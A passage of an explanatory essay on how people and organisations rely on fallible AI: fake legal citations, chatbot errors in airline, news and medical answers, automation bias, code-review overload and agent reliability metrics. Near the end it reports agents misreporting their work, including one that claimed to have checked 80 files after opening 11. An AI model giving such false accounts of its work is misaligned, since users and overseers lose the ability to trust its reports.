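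Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. The number is small compared with the millions of documents that people file in court, but his list includes only errors that someone noticed and a judge wrote about. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged.

### How judges respond

Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, went through the American entries in the database and read several of the orders. By its count, cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 by 12 October 2026. About a fifth of them ended in a professional sanction, and the median sum of money, where there was one, was $3,000. The orders it describes show that judges punish concealment as well as the original mistake:

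| Case | Conduct that counted against the lawyers | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (New York, 2023) | Made false statements after the judge asked questions | $5,000 |
| *People v. Crabill* (Colorado, 2023) | Knew of the problem before a hearing, kept quiet and blamed an intern | Suspension, 90 days of it served |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (Oregon, 2025 to 2026) | Deleted the fake cases but kept the claims about the law that rested on them | $110,204 |
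| *Fletcher v. Experian* (Fifth Circuit, 2026) | Was not forthcoming with the court | $2,500 |
| *Lnu v. Blanche* (Ninth Circuit, 2026) | Did not disclose the use of AI when correcting the brief | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from that court |

Other judges have been more lenient. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a bankruptcy appeal in which a lawyer's brief contained many errors and invented citations. Two of the three Seventh Circuit judges only advised care, while the third wanted sanctions. One state now requires people who file documents to verify that the authorities they cite exist. The Fifth Circuit considered a rule on certifying AI use and decided against it. A ban on ChatGPT alone would not cover every case, because in a Sixth Circuit case from April 2026 the lawyer had used CoCounsel, a product made for lawyers.

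A free tool can confirm in seconds that a case exists, but this check catches only the crudest errors. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports that the company LawDistrict analysed 3,609 errors in court documents and classed 53% as invented citations, 26% as misdescriptions of real cases and 20% as false quotations. Hicks cites a test by Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client didn't need to give up. Citation-checking software would miss such a concession, though a lawyer who knows the client would notice it.

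Judges also receive filings that cite the law accurately but make irrelevant arguments. Law360's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload* describes a Washington state judge who had to explain to someone without a lawyer that a document described the law correctly but had nothing to do with the case. The judge believed the document came from a chatbot. She said people without lawyers can now file ten motions in twenty minutes, where she used to see one or two. The irrelevant document is closer to a failure of common sense than the fake citations in *Mata* are. Chatbots also help people who can't afford a lawyer bring valid claims, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

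### An airline's refund rule

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the reply, a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page on the same website that ruled out claims after travel.

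Moffatt paid full price and applied for the discount within a week, but Air Canada eventually refused it. An Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The case went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims and set out its reasoning in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. To win, Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed its customers a duty of care, that it had carelessly given out misleading information, that relying on this was reasonable, and that doing so had cost money. The third point was the most contestable, because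 the correct rule was one click away. Rivers answered that customers had no reason to trust one page of the website more than another, or to check one against the other. He awarded 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. (Rivers added up the ticket prices wrongly, so Moffatt received ten dollars too little.)

The decision in the Air Canada case doesn't establish that a language model hallucinated, though people often cite it as an example. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place almost three weeks before ChatGPT came out. An employee could have written the reply by hand and got the rule wrong. The error also had little to do with common sense, since nobody can work out an airline's refund policy from everyday knowledge. The airline gave customers the chatbot without making sure that its answers matched company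 rules, and then tried to leave a grieving customer with the cost.

### Questions about the news

Journalists who ask chatbots about their own reporting can spot wrong answers more easily than Moffatt could. For a study published in February 2025, BBC journalists asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news and rated the answers. They found significant problems in 51% of the answers.

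The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, then organised a larger study. Journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed answers from the same four assistants, as the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Significant sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and included crediting a broadcaster with a false claim it had never made, according to the full report by the EBU and BBC. Major errors of accuracy, such as invented details or outdated information, appeared in 20%, as *Journalism.co.uk* reports in *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. Including minor faults, 81% of answers had problems.

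The 45% is an average, and the assistants varied widely. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%. On the BBC's questions, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in the first study to 37% in the second, according to ASIS International.

The findings call for some caution because the raters were judging products that compete with their employers for readers, and the EBU (2025) used the findings to press regulators for stricter enforcement. Both studies also predate the models of 2026. Still, the accuracy errors alone would matter for the 15% of online news consumers under 25 who already got news from AI assistants.

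Most of these faults are false information, which search did not prevent. But some answers presented satire or opinion as fact, and recognising a joke takes common sense. The companies that offered the assistants as a way to follow the news also bear some responsibility, because they could have run the same kind of test before the broadcasters did.

### Medical advice: the Oxford trial

In law and news, the chatbot's answer was usually the problem, but in medicine people can fail to get the right answer from a chatbot that is able to give it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run at the University of Oxford with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday symptoms and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.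 Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups had to consult a language model, which was GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the fourth could use whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 responses. The team also gave the scenarios directly to the models and searched the participants' conversations for relevant conditions:

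| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Participants who named one in their final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

Participants without a chatbot were better at naming a relevant condition than those with one. Their odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, were 1.76 times as high. All the groups chose the right course of action only about 43% of the time, and they tended to underestimate how serious the symptoms were. The models alone averaged 56.3% on that question, which is also unimpressive.

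The table shows two problems. Participants didn't give the model all the information it needed, and they failed to pick out the right suggestions from its replies. The team read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 the participant's first message left out important symptoms. In nine of those, the participant never added any of them. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. Participants' final lists were scarcely better, with 38.7% correct. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

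The models also made errors. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in nearly the same words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model gave someone in the United Kingdom a partial American phone number and then the Australian emergency number.

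Common tests of medical chatbots would not have predicted these results. For some scenarios, models scored above 80% on medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions, while participants who used the models scored below 20%. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models that played patients, the simulated patients identified relevant conditions 60.7% of the time, and their scores across scenarios were unrelated to those of real people.

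The trial's participants were paid volunteers reading about an illness, and a person in pain might describe it more fully, or less. The team collected its data in autumn 2024, so the models are old. Newer ones have more medical knowledge, but a lack of it was not the main obstacle, since the old models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the whole scenario. A model that asks better questions might help. Bean and colleagues point out that doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter. Interviewing is partly a professional skill, but it starts from something most adults know, that a worried person may leave out the important part. The fault therefore lies partly in the models' lack of common sense and partly in any decision to offer chatbots to patients because of exam results.

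### Hazards and benefits in health care

ECRI, an American non-profit that works on patient safety, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first among health technology hazards for 2026. One reason, according to ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*, is that chatbots give expert-sounding answers but are not regulated as medical devices. In one test, ECRI asked a chatbot whether staff could place an electrode used in electrical surgery over a patient's shoulder blade. The chatbot approved the placement, which would have put the patient at risk of burns, according to Fierce Healthcare's *ECRI flags misuse of AI chatbots as a top health tech hazard*.

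The ranking is a judgement by experts, not a count of injuries. ECRI bases it on surveys of its members, published research, its own tests and investigations of incidents, according to Blum's *Misuse of AI chatbots in health care tops 2026 Health Tech Hazard*. The Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026* reports that ECRI tested only general chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and left out products built for health care, such as ChatGPT Health. The answer about electrodes was false specialist information, which common sense would not have corrected. "Misuse" in ECRI's title means acting on such answers without asking someone who knows.

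The most serious claims against chatbots concern suicide. Parents in Florida and California have sued the makers of Character.AI and ChatGPT, alleging that the chatbots contributed to the deaths of their teenage sons. OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT caused the death in the California case. The allegations are hard to assess from outside because many things contribute to a suicide.

AI has also improved care in some trials. In a Swedish trial with about 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI to help read mammograms found 29% more cancers than those working in the usual way, and did 44% less reading. That system is a predictor trained on images, not a chatbot. A 2025 study by OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, is closer to the Oxford trial because it used a language model. The software checked clinicians' notes during the visit and warned them only when it found a possible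 mistake. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the study's 39,849 visits and found 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment among clinicians who had the tool.

OpenAI had an interest in that result, and patients' reported recovery did not differ significantly between the two groups. But the design avoided both problems in the Oxford trial. The model worked from a clinician's notes instead of a layperson's partial description, and the person who read its warning was trained to judge it.

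## 1983 to 2026: Why people and organisations rely on systems that fail

The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* could have looked up the cases, and the operator in Tempe could have watched the road. Their job was to check a machine that is usually right. People are bad at this kind of checking, and recent studies of software companies suggest that employers often make it harder.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

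*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined industrial plants where computers had taken over much of the control that people used to do by hand. Designers tend to see human operators as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. Operators are left with the tasks that designers could not automate, mainly watching for faults and taking over when one occurs. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

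Taking over requires practice. A skilled operator brings a process to a new level with a few small adjustments, while someone out of practice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become a beginner, yet has to take over when something unusual is wrong and the job needs more skill than normal. The operator also lacks a sense of what the plant is doing. People who controlled plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

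Watching is also hard. Experiments published in 1950 found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace the person watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but Bainbridge remarks that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She adds that companies install the computer because it decides better and faster than a person, so a person can't check each decision and can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable.

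She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on operator training. She also suspected that early automated plants were relying on the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later supervisors would not have those skills.

Bainbridge's five-page article bases its argument on other people's studies and includes no new experiment. Parts of it apply better to cars and cockpits than to chatbots, because a lawyer checking a brief has hours rather than seconds. But the lawyer, like a driver or pilot, is tempted to stop checking once the machine has been right for a while.

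### An aid that was right 88 times out of 100

In the 1990s Linda Skitka of the University of Illinois at Chicago and her colleagues measured how much less people check when they rely on automated systems. Her report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 80 students each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. The students had to keep on a moving target with a joystick and press the correct button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. These events happened 100 times in all.

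Half of the students had a computer aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. It was silent for six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters had warned the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the map and gauges were always accurate. The table shows the average number of events each group handled correctly. The report does not give the unaided group's figure in the third row, but it can be calculated from the totals.

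| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| Total | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students without the aid noticed 97% of the events it would have failed to report. Those with the aid noticed 59% of these events and resisted only 35% of its wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six wrong instructions. These figures measure c, the share of errors that reviewers catch, in the formula for expected harm near the start of this account.

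In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), the group with the aid made five more correct responses across all 100 events than the group without it. The abstract emphasises that people without the aid did better, but that was true only of the 12 events on which the aid failed. The aid gained 11.2 correct responses on the other 88 events and lost 6.2 on those 12, so it did more harm than good only if a mistake on the 12 was more than about 1.8 times as serious as one on the 88. That might be the case in a real cockpit, since the faults that a warning system misses may be the strange and dangerous ones.

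The aid alone would have got 88 events right, and the students using it got 88.7, so on balance the students added almost nothing. If they had followed the aid when it was right and stayed as alert as the unaided group when it was wrong, they would have got about 95.

On average, the students underestimated the aid: they thought it caught about 81% of events, when it caught 94%. Knowing that a machine makes mistakes apparently doesn't make people look for them. Students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility made more errors of both kinds, though this is only a correlation. The participants were undergraduates earning course credit, with less at stake than pilots, but Skitka reports that experiments with professional pilots found the same bias.

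### Consultants on the wrong side of the frontier

Office workers who use a language model usually have no warning as clear as a gauge in the red zone. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, examines how this affects skilled professionals. The study first appeared in 2023, and a peer-reviewed journal published it in March 2026, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard (2026).

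Researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of its consulting staff, to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. One set of 18 small tasks, which GPT-4 could do well, involved inventing a product and planning its launch. Consultants with AI finished 12.2% more of these tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced results of 40% higher quality, according to *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier*, an article on One Useful Thing by Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers.

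The other task was a business case that the researchers designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. Consultants had to compare a spreadsheet with interview notes to solve it. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% reached the correct answer. In the two groups with AI, 60.0% and 70.6% did, according to a summary of the study, *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026). Consultants who received an introduction to prompts still did worse than those without AI.

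Dell'Acqua and colleagues write that the tasks AI helps with and those it harms can seem about equally difficult and belong to the same piece of work. They call the boundary between the two a jagged frontier. Consultants given the business case therefore couldn't easily tell that GPT-4 would get it wrong without doing the analysis themselves. The loss was measured on a single task, which the team chose because the model would fail at it, so it doesn't show how often consultants meet such tasks. Newer models might solve this task, but that wouldn't make it any easier to tell which tasks they would get wrong.

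### Developers who felt faster

People can also misjudge whether a tool is helping them. In early 2025 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

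Each programmer listed real jobs that needed doing on the project and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for it. Across 246 jobs, averaging two hours, the team calculated

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without it) − 1,

so a negative S means that AI saved time. The programmers expected an S of −24%. After finishing they believed it had been −20%. The measured figure was +19%, meaning that the jobs took longer when AI was allowed. Outside experts were even further off than the programmers, with economists predicting −39% and machine-learning specialists −38%.

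The group examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. One was that the tools didn't know each project's unwritten conventions, which the programmers had absorbed over years. The car-wash question tests this kind of unstated condition. The result applies to experts working on large, mature projects with high standards, who mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. In a 2024 trial at Google, reported in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues estimated that AI cut the time 96 engineers needed for a set task by about 21%, though the margin of error was large.

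In August 2025 METR began repeating its trial with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 jobs. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time needed by 18% for the 10 returning programmers and by 4% for the 47 new ones, but both intervals include zero (−38% to +9% and −15% to +9%). METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true savings are probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those in the trial said they had held back jobs that they didn't want to do without AI. One programmer completed none of the jobs for which AI was forbidden. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged people from taking part.

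The tools have therefore probably gone from slowing such programmers down to speeding them up, but nobody knows by how much, and the programmers' own estimates are a poor guide. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent claimed that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked instead about the value of their work, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times as much, depending on the wording. Gains in speed can exceed gains in value because some of the jobs people can now do much faster were hardly worth doing. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more of the questions. METR could check the public output of two of them, and judged that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

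The survey's respondents came mainly through METR's contacts and public directories, and only about 2% of the people emailed replied, so the respondents may be unusually keen on AI. But if professionals can lose time with a tool and still believe it saved them time, a manager who asks employees whether to extend its use will get too favourable an answer.

### How much people use AI, and how much they change

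Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed American adults, conducted with the polling company Ipsos. The sample came from a panel recruited by home address, which makes it more representative than a poll of volunteers. Among people who do a given kind of task at work, the share using AI for it ranged from 25% for keeping records to 57% for designing software, with 46% for analysing data and 39% for reading documents. One in five workers said that AI now did at least one task they or their team used to hand to a colleague or contractor.

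The workers kept 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and heavily reworked or redid 5%. They used only 6% with no changes, so they at least seem to read what they get. The poll doesn't show whether they check it for accuracy, because someone who makes few edits may have polished the wording of a false statement or checked every figure and found no mistake. People also use AI when it doesn't clearly help, since about one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before.

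Software developers rely on AI more than most workers. In 2026 more than 70% of them said they used it every day, according to a survey cited in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026).

### Targets, budgets and the review queue

Some employers also push their staff to use AI. Shopify, which makes software for online shops, told its staff that using AI well was "a fundamental expectation", and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't take up the tools, as He and colleagues note. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter, quotes an engineer at a financial technology company who says that hype has created a generous special budget for AI, so far with no effective limit. A technology chief at another company had trouble keeping the finance director's support because the benefits were hard to prove. The economist Daron Acemoglu warned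 in Fortune that businesses rushing to automate everything, including work they shouldn't automate, would waste time and energy and get none of the promised productivity gains.

He and colleagues studied a software company after its chief technology officer set such a target. In June 2025 the officer asked engineers to double their output within twelve months with the help of AI. He measured output by merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that the company has accepted, normally after a colleague has read them. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. It gave the researchers its records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

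The average number of requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The announcement itself had little effect. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with use. The researchers' main estimate, which allows for company-wide changes, is that AI multiplied each developer's output by 1.46. The requests also became larger, so developers had not met the target by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

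The company now had to review 3.1 times as many requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers:

| Review of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A person approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI program reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, and since there were 3.1 times as many requests, the number of unreviewed ones rose roughly ninefold. People wrote comments on about 1.7 times as many requests as before, so they were doing more careful reviewing in total, but not enough to keep up with the machines' output.

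This reliance might be justified. The share of requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss security holes, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. Bug fixes per developer also grew an estimated 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all requests, and the records don't show whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones. He et al. claim only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

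For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026, about 9% of those they emailed. Compared with the time before AI wrote code, 56% found it harder to keep up with reviews and 22% found it easier. In the same comparison, 47% said they more often did a less thorough review than they wanted, while 19% said they did so less often. Many also felt more pressure to hurry, and one said of colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review."

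Reviewers used to read code less closely when it came from an experienced colleague with a good record. Now they often can't tell how closely that colleague looked at it before sending it, and one said that every request needs as much scrutiny as an intern's. In the survey, 49% said they more often met authors who couldn't explain or justify their own changes, while 26% said they met them less often.

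Bainbridge's concern about skills appears here too. Among respondents, 62% agreed and 19% disagreed that reviewing felt less like a chance to mentor others. One interviewee was reluctant to let an AI agent do his reviews because reading other people's changes was his main way of knowing what was happening in the product. Operators used to come in early to get a similar sense of the plant. He would need that knowledge if the agent failed.

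### When trust is too low

People can also trust a machine too little. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant whose operators switched it to manual control at night unless a manager was present. She thought the main reason was that skill matters to people's status and self-respect. In experiments reported in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had seen a forecasting program make mistakes were less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. They forgave the human's mistakes more readily. A hospital or bank whose staff reject a more accurate program for this reason will make more errors than one that uses it.

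People working without these systems also make mistakes. Skitka's unaided students got 16 of 100 events wrong, and 15.5% of the consultants without AI got the business case wrong. Checking a system also adds work. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which operators performed worse with a computer aid, because they still made every decision themselves and had to check the computer as well.

Checking an output is worth the effort when

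e × c × s > k,

where e is the chance that the output is wrong, c the chance that the reviewer catches the error, s the cost of an error that gets through and k the cost of the check. If a system is wrong 2% of the time, a reviewer catches half of its errors and each error costs $100, then a check is worth one dollar, or one minute of a person who earns $60 an hour. Anyone who spends ten minutes on it is wasting money. If an error costs $100,000, the same check is worth $1,000.

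By this standard, much of the light editing in Epoch AI's poll may be sensible. But the user has to know e, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that it can change sharply between tasks that look alike. A user who has stopped checking has no way to notice the change. c is also uncertain, and a company that counts on its reviewers will usually overestimate it.

### Which kinds of checking work

Skitka's group tested several ways of raising c in a second experiment, with 144 students on a similar set of simulated flights. Some students flew alone and others in pairs. Some were told that they could check the aid's instructions against the map and gauges, some that they must, and the rest learned about automation bias, including the two kinds of error it causes and how to avoid them. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

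Only the training about automation bias made a significant difference. Students who had it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those told they could check and 3.31 for those told they must. None of the measures reduced the number of events students missed when the aid was silent. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that pairs did no better than people working alone. The co-pilot had arithmetic problems to do at the same time, which may have limited their help, but second reviewers in real workplaces usually have other work too.

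Making people answer for the result doesn't reliably help either. In a simulator study of airline pilots, holding them accountable made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not they were held accountable, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

These results are discouraging for organisations that rely mainly on telling people to verify AI output. The disclaimer under a chatbot's answer resembles the "Verify" prompt, which had no measurable effect. Training helps somewhat, but warning people about false statements does little to help them notice what the system leaves out. An omitted symptom or legal deadline is more like the events the aid failed to report.

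The obvious alternative is to add a second machine to review the code. At the company that Newman and colleagues studied, 82% of respondents had used AI to review code, and most said that it improved their reviews and made them faster. Yet those who used it found it slightly harder to keep up with the volume, perhaps because the busiest people were the first to try it. The developers rated other measures as more helpful. They wanted the company to value reviewing, give people time for it, and write down the unspoken knowledge about its code so that AI tools could use it. They also wanted developers to run an AI review on their own code and fix the problems before asking a colleague to look. These are opinions, and nobody has tested the measures in a trial.

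There is better evidence for reversing the roles, so that the software checks the person's work. In the Penda Health study in Nairobi, clinicians made their own decisions and the software only warned them of possible mistakes. The clinicians kept practising their skills and didn't have to monitor a machine that was nearly always right. This saves less labour than letting the machine do the work, which is presumably why fewer companies choose it.

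Bainbridge proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is too late. She advised against inserting artificial failures to keep people awake, since they would then stop trusting the system. Where a process can fail within seconds, she thought a person could not serve as a safeguard. Such a process needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and if engineers can't provide one and failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build it.

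## 2025 to 2026: Agents that act with little supervision

The operators Bainbridge described had to watch the plant, but many companies buy AI agents so that nobody has to watch the work. An agent can then write code or clear a backlog of files overnight. When an unsupervised agent makes a mistake, it builds its next steps on that mistake, and some mistakes, such as deleting the only copy of a file, can't be undone.

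### Errors that build on each other

Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the whole job. If the steps are independent, the agent completes n steps without a mistake with probability

pⁿ.

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 chance of completing 100 steps, so it fails nearly two such jobs in three. To succeed four times out of five, it would have to get each step right about 99.8% of the time.

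Real agents can do better than this because they can notice and repair mistakes. A programming agent that runs a test and gets an error message can rewrite the faulty line. If it repairs a share r of its mistakes, the probability becomes

(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ.

If p is still 99%, an agent that repairs nine mistakes in ten completes 100 steps about 90% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's measure of task length, attributes the growth in the length of tasks that agents can complete mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

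An agent's errors aren't independent either. METR runs each agent six times on each task. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each run were a coin toss, all six would succeed or all six would fail on only 2 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 3% of tasks. So success depends a lot on the task. A company could benefit from this if it knew which tasks an agent always fails, but the consultants with the business case couldn't tell in advance that GPT-4 would get it wrong.

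Repairing a mistake also requires noticing it. A failed test reveals a mistake at once, but a wrong refund or a missing file may go unnoticed for weeks. The agent's own report can hide the mistake too. In Nolan (2026), *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, Stuart Russell describes a user who gave Anthropic's Claude Code 80 files to check and correct. The agent reported that it had finished all 80, but it had opened only 11. This is a second-hand story about one user, but OpenAI has acknowledged that its coding agent Codex sometimes claimed to have completed very difficult or impossible tasks, including a request to change code that did not exist.

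A mistake can also start with the person who gives the instructions. *XYEval* (2026) added misleading suggestions to standard agent tests and compared the results with those on the original tests. On a set of customer-service tasks, GPT-5.5's average score fell from 89.1 to 68.8 and Claude Opus 4.8's from 89.2 to 79.2. Gemini 3.7 Flash, however, did slightly better with the bad advice on one set of programming tasks. A colleague who knew the job would often question a bad suggestion before starting, whereas an agent that accepts it may take dozens of technically correct steps in the wrong direction.

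### How long a task an agent can complete

METR measures an agent by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length means the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Experts work through more than a hundred tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity while METR times them. The agent attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time t. The curve can be written as

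P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% time horizon, the human time at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon doesn't say how long the agent runs, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

In August 2025, METR first estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. Its horizon at 80% success was only about 25 minutes. Extending the same curve to 99% success gives about half a minute, but this is a rough extrapolation. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short. Buyers should be careful with the 50% figure, because an agent with a two-hour horizon fails about half of two-hour jobs and so may be unfit to do them unsupervised.

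METR's 2025 paper estimated that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam says the best models' 80% horizon grew from a few seconds in early 2020 to about four hours with Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026.

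The best agents have since come to succeed at so many of METR's tasks that METR warns it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with them. With fewer failures to analyse, the results also depend more on METR's statistical choices. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for them than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

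METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, because they come with complete instructions and an automatic check of the result. The people METR timed knew as little about each task's background as a new employee would, so someone who knew the project could often finish sooner. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check.

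In November 2026 METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's summary of an *MIT Technology Review* report, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models continued to improve exponentially on some kinds of work but were weaker where the work called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Judgement of this kind is partly a professional skill, so these results don't measure common sense directly.

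Naam thinks METR's figures greatly overstate what agents can do in real work, based on data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of agents. By his reading, agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear or unsolvable requests. Horizons projected from benchmark scores were 41 and 33 times as long. Naam attributes part of the gap to the human times, since a specialist may be as much as ten times faster than the people METR timed, but that would still leave a three- or fourfold difference. The size of the gap is uncertain because his projections rely on a rule of thumb linking another index to METR's horizons, but METR's own findings on messy work also suggest that its figures overstate what agents can do.

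### Knowing which runs will fail

METR's claim that agents have become more reliable seems to conflict with Rabanser's study, which found little improvement over two years, but the two groups measured different things. METR's horizon rises whenever an agent succeeds more often on longer tasks, while Rabanser and colleagues tried to separate reliability from the rate of success.

Most models coped well in tests where tools failed at random with a probability of 20%. The models were more sensitive to changes in the wording of the instructions, although the newest ones had improved modestly. This is an odd weakness, because a person who can work around a broken tool is unlikely to be confused by a paraphrase.

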